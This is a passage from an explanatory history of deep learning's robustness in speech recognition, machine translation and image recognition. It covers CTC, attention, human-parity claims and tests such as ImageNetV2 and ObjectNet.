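The features probably carried over because telling a thousand categories apart requires detecting textures, shapes and parts that also occur in other pictures. Only the final layer has to be specific to those categories. Donahue and colleagues found that the outputs of a late layer, but not those of the first, separated indoor from outdoor pictures, although nobody had trained the network to do so.

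Each new task still required training a separate classifier on labelled examples for that task, so these results did not eliminate the brittleness. They do show that the features were much less specialised than the task on which the network had learned them.

### Why both fields changed when they did

In speech recognition, the Switchboard result was persuasive because other groups could compare their systems on the same public test. Their results on larger and messier collections of speech then made it hard to dismiss the Switchboard result as peculiar to one laboratory.

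The Toronto team later recalled that, around the time of their own work, the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet's margin impressed the field, but researchers debated whether a method for labelling whole pictures would also help to locate objects in them. Girshick and colleagues showed in 2013 that it did. Razavian and colleagues report that Girshick's method scored 46.2% on PASCAL VOC 2007 with ImageNet features unchanged, already about 10% better than the previous best, and 53.1% after further training on the new pictures. According to the Toronto team, the field switched to deep networks within a year or two of the contest.

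Labelled data explains the timing better in vision than in speech. Before ImageNet, most labelled picture collections had only tens of thousands of images. Even ImageNet received little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In speech, the deep network beat the mixture models when trained on the same 309 hours of Switchboard recordings, which dated from the 1990s.

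Computing power mattered in both fields. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use graphics processors for calculations other than graphics. Hinton and colleagues report that these processors made training speech networks 10 to 100 times faster. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its six days of training would have taken from two months to more than a year and a half without them.

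The contribution of new training methods is harder to judge. Pre-training revived interest in deep networks for speech. In this method, each layer first learns, without labels, to model patterns in the output of the layer below. But pre-training lowered the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point, and AlexNet did not use it. Researchers found that they could get much of the benefit by carefully choosing the size of the random starting weights. Pre-training may have mattered mostly because it led people to try deep networks again.

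### Little testing on unfamiliar data

Nearly all these gains were measured on test data that closely resembled the training data. ImageNet's test pictures came from the same collection as its training pictures, and most showed the object near the centre. Razavian and colleagues used other collections but trained a new classifier on each, so they did not measure how well a finished system performs on unfamiliar pictures. Yu and colleagues note that the Switchboard test calls were also very similar to the training calls.

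Yu and colleagues also tested speech networks on recordings unlike those used in training. One network, trained on voice searches recorded on smartphones, got 27.5% of words wrong on similar recordings. When the researchers removed the upper half of the frequencies, leaving roughly what an ordinary telephone line carries, the error rate rose to 53.5%. People can talk over such lines without much trouble, so the network was brittle in the way earlier systems had been. When the researchers also removed those frequencies from part of the training speech, the error rate on the reduced recordings fell to 29.3%, while the rate on full-frequency recordings rose by less than one percentage point.

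Noise had a similar effect. On newspaper sentences read aloud, a network trained only on clean speech had an error rate of 30.6%, while one trained on both clean and noisy speech had an average error rate of 13.4%. The best older system did as well as the second network, but it had to adapt to the speaker and the surroundings, whereas the network transcribed everything in one pass with fixed weights. The network's test recordings contained only the six kinds of noise it had been trained on: street traffic, a train station, a car, babble, a restaurant and an airport.

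## 2014 to 2017: one trained network replaces the chain of parts

By 2014, neural networks had replaced individual parts of speech recognisers, but people still designed the chain around them. In end-to-end learning, developers instead train one network to turn the raw input into the final output, such as a recording into text or a German sentence into an English one. They need only examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Training adjusts every weight to reduce errors in the final output, whereas engineers had tuned each part of the chain separately.

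Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that neural translation "sidesteps many brittle design choices" of phrase-based translation. If so, end-to-end learning might itself make systems more robust.

### How errors pass down a chain

Suppose a pipeline has four parts, each right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the output and the parts' mistakes are independent, the pipeline is right this often:

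0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

It fails on nearly one input in five, although each part fails on only one in twenty.

This model is rough, mainly because the mistakes are seldom independent. A crackling telephone line, for example, can cause mistakes in several parts at once. The pipeline would be right 95% of the time if all four parts failed on the same 5% of inputs, and 80% of the time if no two failed on the same input, so independence is close to the worst case. Later parts can also correct earlier mistakes, as when a language model rates "lunch" as more likely than "launch".

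A chain of parts can also make a small mistake worse. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example from a system that translates German speech into spoken English. The speaker said "Mogadischu ist die Hauptstadt von Somalia" (Mogadishu is the capital of Somalia), and the first network wrote the city's name as "UgoDIShu". The speech synthesiser treated this as four words and pronounced the "D" and the "I" as separate letters, which made the name unintelligible. A single network trained to translate speech directly into speech mostly copied the German pronunciation, which people could understand, but the chain produced better translations overall.

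A chain can also lose information even when every part works correctly. A transcript does not normally show which word the speaker stressed, so a program that translates it cannot use that information.

### Connectionist temporal classification

One obstacle to end-to-end speech recognition was that transcripts don't show when each letter occurs in the audio. A second of sound contains about 100 frames, while its transcript may contain ten letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006, lets a network learn without being given the timing of each letter.

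For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol called the blank, written here as "–". To turn a string of these symbols into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks:

h h – e l l – l o o → h – e l – l o → h e l l o

The blank between the two l's keeps them apart. Without it, "h h e l l l o" would become "helo".

Many strings give the same text. With three frames, "at" can come from aat, att, at–, a–t or –at. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

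| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The string a–t has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. Adding the probabilities of the other four strings gives "at" a total probability of 0.519. Deep Speech 2 was trained to raise this total for each correct transcript, so nobody had to mark the frame in which each letter began.

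Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the recording, the symbols in different frames are independent. CTC therefore keeps a milder form of the assumption that had caused problems for hidden Markov models. Developers usually added a separate language model to correct the spelling, so many of these recognisers still had two parts.

### Encoders, decoders and attention

CTC produces its output in the same order as the input, which suits speech but not translation. Translation systems instead used two networks trained together. The encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time. The probability of a translation y₁, y₂, y₃ … of a sentence x is

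P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each word thus depends on the whole source sentence and on everything written so far, which was not true of phrase-based systems.

Early versions compressed the whole sentence into one list of fixed length and translated long sentences badly. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a remedy called attention. The encoder keeps a separate list xₜ for each source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder gives every source word a score sₜ for its relevance at that moment, converts the scores into weights pₜ that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average a of the lists:

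pₜ = exp(sₜ) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all source words)

a = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

Moses translated "Menschen beschreibt Putin" as "people describes putin". If the three German words get scores of 0, 1 and 3 before the neural decoder writes its first English word, the exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%. The decoder then works mainly from "Putin" and can put the subject first, with no fixed penalty for skipping two words. Training both networks on translated sentences also teaches them how to score the words.

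In 2015 William Chan and colleagues applied the same design to speech in a system called Listen, Attend and Spell. Its encoder condenses the audio frames, and its decoder writes the transcript letter by letter. Because each letter depends on the letters before it, the network can learn spelling and common word sequences without a separate language model.

These networks were recurrent, so they processed a sentence one step at a time, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses attention instead of recurrence. Each layer combines information from all the words in the sentence to update the list of numbers for each word, and extra numbers record the word order. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a sentence at once, which suits graphics processors. Most later language models are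 transformers.

### Google's 2016 translation system

Wu and colleagues built a recurrent system with attention and two networks of eight layers each. Simple stacks trained well up to four layers but barely at six, so they added each layer's input to its output, which made deeper stacks trainable. One English-to-French model took about six days to train on 96 graphics processors. The system handled rare words by splitting them into common pieces, so "feud" became "fe" and "ud".

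Bilingual raters then compared it with Google's phrase-based system and with human translators. For each language pair, they scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale of 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
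| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the phrase-based and human scores the neural system closed. From Spanish to English, it closed 0.315 points of a 0.500-point gap, or 63%. Wu and colleagues describe the overall result as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%, but the raters scored each translation as a whole and did not count errors.

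The advantage over the phrase-based system is convincing and appears in all six directions. The near-tie with human translators in some directions is weaker evidence, because the sentences were fairly simple and stood alone, and Wu and colleagues noticed that raters did not always fully understand them. Google's training collections were also 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones and presumably contained plenty of news and encyclopaedia text, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the system translates unfamiliar material.

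Some hand-designed steps also remained. Neural systems sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated, so the program adjusted the scores of candidate translations for length and penalised those that seemed to leave out some source words. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of both corrections by experiment. On one English-to-French test, the corrections raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

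### Unfamiliar text and small training sets

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural translation under harder conditions. They trained neural and phrase-based systems on five kinds of German-English text: laws, medical documents, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on all five. Averaging their BLEU scores gives:

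| Training and test text | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one kind, tested on the same kind | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| Trained on one kind, tested on another | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Trained on all five kinds | 31.0 | 31.7 |

Both methods were extremely brittle on unfamiliar text, where the neural systems lost 87% of their score and the phrase-based systems lost 78%. The phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 unfamiliar combinations. These tests were severe, since hardly anyone would use a system trained only on the Koran to translate software manuals. Still, they show that replacing the pipeline with one network was not enough to remove brittleness.

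The systems also failed in different ways, which the scores don't show. For "Schaue um dich herum" (look around you), the phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously broken. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which has a different meaning but is fluent enough that someone who knew no German could easily believe it.

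Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern. On unfamiliar text, phrase-based translations mostly kept the meaning but read badly, while neural ones mostly read well but lost the meaning. Several remedies raised BLEU scores, but with them neural translation kept the meaning only slightly better than the phrase-based system did. Neural translation failed the third test of a cure on this kind of text because it replaced the old failure with a less visible one.

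Neural systems also needed more data. Koehn and Knowles trained English-to-Spanish systems on fractions of a collection with 386 million English words. With 1/1,024 of it, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With that little data, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at 1/16 of the data, scoring 25.7 against 24.7, and led by 31.1 to 28.4 with the whole collection. Adding a language model trained on two billion words of extra text raised the phrase-based system's score only to 30.4.

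The other four challenges gave mixed results:

- **Rare words.** The neural system translated 60.1% of words absent from its training data correctly, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. When it failed, though, it could mislead. Where the German police "einkesselte" (closed in on) a man, it wrote that they "stabbed" him, while the phrase-based system left the German verb untranslated.
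- **Long sentences.** The neural system was better up to about 60 word pieces and worse beyond that. Above 80, its translations were much too short.
- **Word alignment.** Attention weights do not reliably show which source word produced which output word. In one German-to-English system, the source word with the highest weight matched the conventional alignment only 14.9% of the time, although the translations were good.
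- **Search.** Phrase-based systems generally improved when the program compared more partial translations. Neural ones improved only up to a point and then got worse, mostly because a wider search favoured translations that were too short.

### The same challenges with language models

*Salute the Classic* (2024) repeats much of this work with Llama 2, a language model already trained on a huge collection of mostly English text. The researchers trained it further on German-English translations and compared it with transformers trained only on translations. Llama 2 largely overcame two of the six challenges, the need for translated text and the difficulty of long sentences.

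A version with 7 billion weights reached its best BLEU score, 41.6, after training on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. More pairs made it worse, perhaps by disturbing what it had already learned. A version with 13 billion weights did best with 10,000 pairs. These small amounts were enough mainly for languages that were well represented in the original training text. Hebrew, which made up less than 0.005% of that text, still needed many translated examples. On documents of more than 500 words, the smaller version scored 38.4, although its translation examples were single sentences. The ordinary transformer's score fell to 0.4 on long texts.

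Unfamiliar kinds of text remained difficult. Llama 2 scored 62.0 on laws after training on translated laws, but up to 40 points lower after training on the Koran. One version trained on medical text translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident". This experiment doesn't show how well a language model translates without such narrow training, which may have biased the model towards one vocabulary and style. After training on all five kinds of text together, the larger version beat the specialised versions on four kinds and scored 0.3 points lower on the Koran.

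Rare words also remained a problem. For words that occurred three or four times, Llama 2's translations were correct 35% of the time, compared with 42% for the ordinary transformer. However, that group contained only 28 different words, and the transformer had learned from 100 times as many translated sentences. Llama 2 was more accurate on common words.

Llama 2's attention weights were no use for aligning words. It also took about 30 seconds per translation, compared with 0.3 seconds for the transformer. The researchers did not repeat the test of very wide searches. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and both versions tested were small, so its remaining failures are poor evidence about the best current systems.

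### Hybrid recognisers held their own

In speech recognition, the older hybrid design remained competitive for several years. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Luescher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) compared a hybrid recogniser with an end-to-end one that used attention. Both used similar recurrent networks and learned from the same 960 hours of audiobook recordings. The hybrid's word error rate was 15% lower on clean recordings and 40% lower on more difficult ones. Its advantage was larger with only 100 hours of training speech.

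As in translation, the end-to-end network needed more training examples. The hybrid started with a pronunciation dictionary and a model of how sounds follow one another, while the end-to-end network had to learn both from the recordings. The comparison excluded data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training recordings), which might have helped the end-to-end system more. It also tested difficult recordings rather than an unfamiliar kind of speech, so it is more direct evidence about accuracy than about brittleness.

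### Cascaded and direct speech translation

Speech translation allows a longer-running comparison between chained and single systems. A cascade transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, while a direct system translates the speech without an intermediate text. By the 2020s, both parts of a cascade were usually large neural networks, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing the transcript between them.

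Direct systems have fewer examples to learn from. Many recordings have transcripts and many texts have translations, but far fewer recordings have translations. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compares a direct system with a cascade made of matching networks. The direct system performed better when both used all the training data, but worse when they used only part of it.

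When trained on equal data, a single network can do considerably better than a cascade of separate parts. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) reports an improvement of about 8% on a measure of subtitle quality, with gains in every language tested. The cascade divided its transcript into subtitle blocks and translated them one at a time. When it put a boundary in the wrong place, the translation part could not use the words on the other side, so the error carried over into the translation.

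But developers can usually give a cascade more data. IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, runs contests between the two designs. According to *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023), cascades were still the best method for translating finished recordings in the 2022 and 2023 contests. The two designs were about equally good at translating speech as it was spoken, where a direct system avoids the delay of passing text between two networks. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024) also found them closely matched for most of the Indian languages it covers.

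*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades again came out ahead in the 2024 and 2025 contests. The paper's own, broader study compared 12 cascades, four direct systems and six language models that accept speech as input, using 16 test collections that included noise, accents, hesitations and long talks. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but two of the speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat the best cascades in various settings. The older type of direct system trailed both the cascades and the speech language models. All the models had fewer than 32 billion weights, so the largest commercial systems might rank differently.

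OWSM, one of the direct systems, translated very badly alone but closed most of the gap when it only transcribed the speech and a language model translated the transcript. Its main weakness therefore seems to have been handling language rather than recognizing speech. A language model provides that ability whether it is built into the network or runs after it, which would explain why the best systems of both designs performed similarly.

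Developers still choose between cascades and end-to-end models according to the task. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) describes a combination of existing models for ordinary translation and a single end-to-end model for following varied spoken instructions. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) presents another cascade, which its developers chose partly because cascades had done best the year before. The rules of IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) allow both designs.

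### What end-to-end training contributed

End-to-end training removed particular causes of failure, such as scoring phrases in isolation and applying a fixed penalty for changing word order. It also let networks improve faster than phrase-based systems as training data grew. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, going from 1/16 of the training data to all of it raised the neural system's score by 5.4 points and the phrase-based system's by 3.7.

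A single network was also easier to apply to new languages. Wu and colleagues used the same implementation for many language pairs without adjusting it to each. A speech recogniser that learns directly from recordings and transcripts needs no expert to write a pronunciation dictionary for each new language, and no older recogniser to label its frames. This made it much easier to train on very large and varied collections of recordings.

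The robustness seems to have come mostly from the variety of the training data. Koehn and Knowles's neural systems were nearly useless outside the one kind of text they were trained on, but a single network trained on all five kinds did about as well on average as the five specialized systems. The success of cascades also supports this explanation, since a chain of two broadly trained networks often beat a single network trained on fewer suitable examples.

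## 2015 to 2020: claims of human parity and tests on unfamiliar data

From 2015, several groups reported that deep networks had reached human parity, meaning that they scored as well as people on a particular test. Most of the tests used the same kind of material as the training data, so parity did not show that the networks could cope with unfamiliar inputs as well as people do. The human scores also depended heavily on who the people were and how carefully they worked.

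### One person's score on ImageNet

The best-known human score for ImageNet comes from one researcher. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) compares Karpathy's own labelling with that of GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's contest. Karpathy built a web page that showed 13 example pictures for each category, practised for a long time and then labelled 1,500 test pictures. His top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small objects, abstract images and photographs taken through colour filters. Karpathy mostly confused similar breeds of dog or did not know that a category existed.

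*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best network had a top-5 error of about 4% by 2018. That is lower than Karpathy's error rate, but his score partly measured how well he had memorised ImageNet's list of categories, and someone who mixes up two kinds of terrier can still see that the animal is a dog.

### Deep Speech 2 and human transcribers

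Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, compared an end-to-end speech recogniser built at Baidu with people on a wide range of recordings. They trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech, added noise to 40% of the utterances, and did not adapt it to any of the test conditions. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, transcribed each clip, and only the better transcript counted. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

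| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1992 test | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Newspaper text read aloud, 1993 test | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, difficult | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Continental European accents | 17.55 | 12.76 |
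| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Newspaper text, quiet room | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| Newspaper text, real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Newspaper text, artificial noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The system beat people on three of the four sets of read speech, but did worse than them on every set with accents or noise. The near-tie on Indian accents is probably misleading, because most of the workers lived in the United States and Indian listeners would presumably have made far fewer mistakes.

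The noise results are the best evidence on brittleness because the same sentences were used in the quiet room and on the bus, in the café, in the street and in the pedestrian area. Real noise multiplied the system's error rate by 6.5 and people's by 3.4. (Lohn, whose figures for the system differ by up to 0.2 points, used audiobooks as the quiet condition, which makes both increases look smaller.) Still, Baidu's previous system got 68% of words wrong in the same noise.

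More training data reduced speech recognition errors by about the same proportion on noisy recordings as on ordinary ones. When Amodei and colleagues increased the training speech from 120 to 12,000 hours, the error rate on their ordinary development recordings fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, and the rate on noisy ones fell from 51.0% to 13.6%. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 5, which matters a great deal to users, but the noisy rate was still 1.6 times the ordinary one, down from 1.7 times.

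### Telephone conversations

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the usual 4% estimate of human error in transcribing telephone conversations to a "personal communication" and measured human performance themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week. One week the researchers added a standard test to the batch without telling the transcribers. The test's two parts are Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat.

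Microsoft's system, which combined many networks, slightly beat the transcribers on both parts. IBM then repeated the measurement with more careful transcribers. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people transcribe the calls independently. Each listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior transcriber then checked the work. The word error rates, in per cent, were:

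| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's weakest transcriber | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

The human scores differ most on CallHome, largely because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. For example, they omitted "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may skip words they are unsure of or feel pressure to work fast. IBM's figure is a better estimate of what people can hear, while Microsoft's is a fair estimate of what a customer gets from a transcription company.

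Whether the systems look brittle also depends on which transcribers they are compared with. The error rates of Microsoft's transcribers and Microsoft's system both nearly doubled from Switchboard to CallHome. The error rate of IBM's best transcriber rose by a third, while that of IBM's system rose by 87%. Saon and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, which consisted almost entirely of conversations like those in Switchboard. Parity on Switchboard was also measured on mostly familiar voices, since 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations.

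### Chinese news in English

Microsoft made a similar claim for translation in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers read individual Chinese sentences from news articles, each with one English translation, and scored how accurately the translation gave the meaning, from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system, a combination of nine models, averaged 69.0, compared with 68.5 for a professional translation and 54.1 for Google Translate. Another human translation, which WMT had used as its official reference, averaged 62.1.

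Hassan and colleagues did not claim that their translations were error-free or that the result would hold for other languages and kinds of text. They released their data, which let other researchers check the result.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators the same translations and asked which of two versions better expressed the Chinese. On single sentences, the translators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human one 41% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the machine's version 37% of the time and the human one 52% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Translators who saw only the English preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

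Some machine translation errors are noticeable only when a reader sees the whole article. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might seem acceptable on its own, but together they would confuse a reader. The system translated every sentence separately, so it had no way to keep names consistent.

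Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different problem. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The original Chinese sentences had 13% more distinct words for the same length of text. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. They ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's on original Chinese, but put Microsoft's slightly ahead on Chinese translated from English, where the difference was not significant.

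The evaluators' expertise also mattered. On text originally written in Chinese, the professionals distinguished the human translation from Microsoft's much more clearly than the researchers did, and they agreed with each other more often.

It is hard to say how much each flaw contributed. Läubli and colleagues also used only original Chinese articles, yet their translators showed no significant preference on single sentences, which suggests that the lack of context was the main flaw. But only 189 of their judgements were not ties, too few to detect a small difference reliably. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' scores for original Chinese sentences and found that the human translation scored significantly higher even without context. The two groups later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho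 and colleagues, 2020), which reports that the professional translations also contained significantly fewer errors.

The parity claim therefore did not hold for whole articles written in Chinese, which are what most users would want to translate. The system was still strong, since experienced translators preferred its version of an entire article more than a third of the time.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

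These disputes were mostly about how to measure human performance. Recht and colleagues instead tested the networks on new pictures. To build ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 pictures, they followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and had Mechanical Turk workers pick out those that showed each category.

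All the models did worse on the new test. The best one fell from 83% to 72% in top-1 accuracy and from 96% to 90% in top-5 accuracy. The winner of the 2013 contest had scored 89% in top-5 accuracy on the old test, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance could not explain a drop of this size, since a set of 10,000 pictures gives a margin of error of about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years choosing whatever designs happened to score well on the old test pictures. If so, recent models should have gained on the old pictures without gaining much on the new ones. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their top-1 accuracies lay close to a straight line:

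new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. This shows that the progress was real, though it doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

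Recht and colleagues think that the new pictures were slightly harder for the models. They recorded what share of the workers had selected each picture for its category, and built three test sets with different average shares:

| Average share of workers selecting a picture | Change in top-1 accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

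All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source, but accuracy varied by 14 points across them, about as much as between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. The average share for the old test was 71%, so ImageNetV2 should have been no harder by this measure. But the shares came from as few as ten workers per picture, and with such rough estimates the researchers may have included harder pictures than they intended.

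A simple model shows how a change in difficulty can produce a straight line. Suppose each network has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ puts accuracy on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. On that scale, accuracy on each test set rises linearly with skill, so plotting accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other gives a straight line. In a made-up example where every picture has difficulty 0 in the old set and 0.5 in the new one, a network with skill 1 falls from 84% to 69%, and one with skill 1.5 falls from 93% to 84%. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and do not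 claim that it is the true explanation.

People do about equally well on both tests. The better networks stayed close to the line, so they had almost no effective robustness.

### Chairs on their sides

ImageNetV2 changed as little as possible, but *ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, deliberately varied the object's orientation, its location and the camera's position, which tend to stay constant in photographs from the web. The team paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with random instructions for all three, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, which should have made them easy to recognise.

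The collection has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared categories, the performance of leading networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45%. Newer networks did better than older ones, but the gap remained large. People rarely find the pictures confusing, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019).

The size of the drop is disputed. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the researchers should have isolated the object in question instead of running the networks on whole scenes, which often contain several objects. Naming the table under a teapot is a different kind of mistake from failing to recognise a teapot on its side. Mistakes of the first kind could account for part of the drop, though ImageNet's pictures often contain several objects too.

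Barbu and colleagues provide no training pictures and forbid developers from adjusting models on the test pictures, because training on pictures of sideways chairs could hide a model's brittleness.

### Why the human comparison was uneven

ImageNet networks learned from about 1,200 labelled pictures per category, while Karpathy's web page showed human labellers 13 examples of each. Most of the speakers in the Switchboard test were also in the recognisers' training data, but the transcribers had presumably never heard them before. The networks were therefore tested under the conditions they had been trained for, while the people were doing an unfamiliar task with knowledge acquired elsewhere.

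This lowers human scores for reasons that have little to do with seeing or hearing, such as not knowing dog breeds. It also means that a person and a network with equal scores may perform differently on other data. Someone who labels 95% of ImageNet's pictures correctly without much training on them will probably do about as well on another collection, while a network with the same score may lose ten points or more.

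Some choices favoured people instead. Amodei and colleagues used the correct transcript to pick the better of two workers' attempts, which an ordinary user could not do. Their human baselines in Mandarin also differed widely. Five people working together had an error rate of 4.0% on 100 short utterances, compared with 3.7% for the system. One person working alone had an error rate of 9.7% on another 250, compared with 5.7% for the system.

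Testing people and machines before and after a change in the data avoids much of this difficulty. If the people are careless or know little about the categories, that will affect their scores on both tests, so it will still be informative to compare how far people's and machines' scores drop.

### The evidence by 2020

Deep learning had greatly improved average accuracy, but background noise, casual conversation, whole articles and unusual camera angles still reduced accuracy much more for machines than for people. On this evidence, none of the three tasks met the standard for a cure, and most of the results fitted the recurring-pattern thesis.

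Lohn points out that even on familiar data, the best ImageNet models of 2020 still failed more than once in 100 uses, a rate that would meet only the lowest level of a common industrial safety standard.

Scores on ImageNetV2's unfamiliar pictures rose steadily with scores on familiar ones, which fits the thesis less well. If success within a paradigm stayed fragile, the scores on unfamiliar pictures should have improved little. The remaining gap between the two scores might have reflected a limit of deep learning itself or only the narrowness of the training data. Recht and colleagues' experiment could not separate these explanations, because the networks had learned from ImageNet's training pictures.

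## 2020 to 2022: training on web-scale data

In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI trained networks of fairly standard design on huge collections of loosely labelled pictures and speech from the internet. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data shrank sharply for both, which suggests that much of it had come from narrow training data rather than a limit of deep learning itself.

### Remedies that did little

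This outcome was not obvious in 2020. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that developers had tried to make robust, for example by training them on distorted pictures. These efforts often helped with artificial distortions but did little for natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied collections raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy lost on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

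Training on more pictures did not always improve effective robustness, which was about zero for one network trained on 300 million pictures. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full set, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They concluded that robustness on real data would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

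### How CLIP learns

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. At each training step, CLIP received 32,768 pictures and their captions and had to match each caption to its picture.

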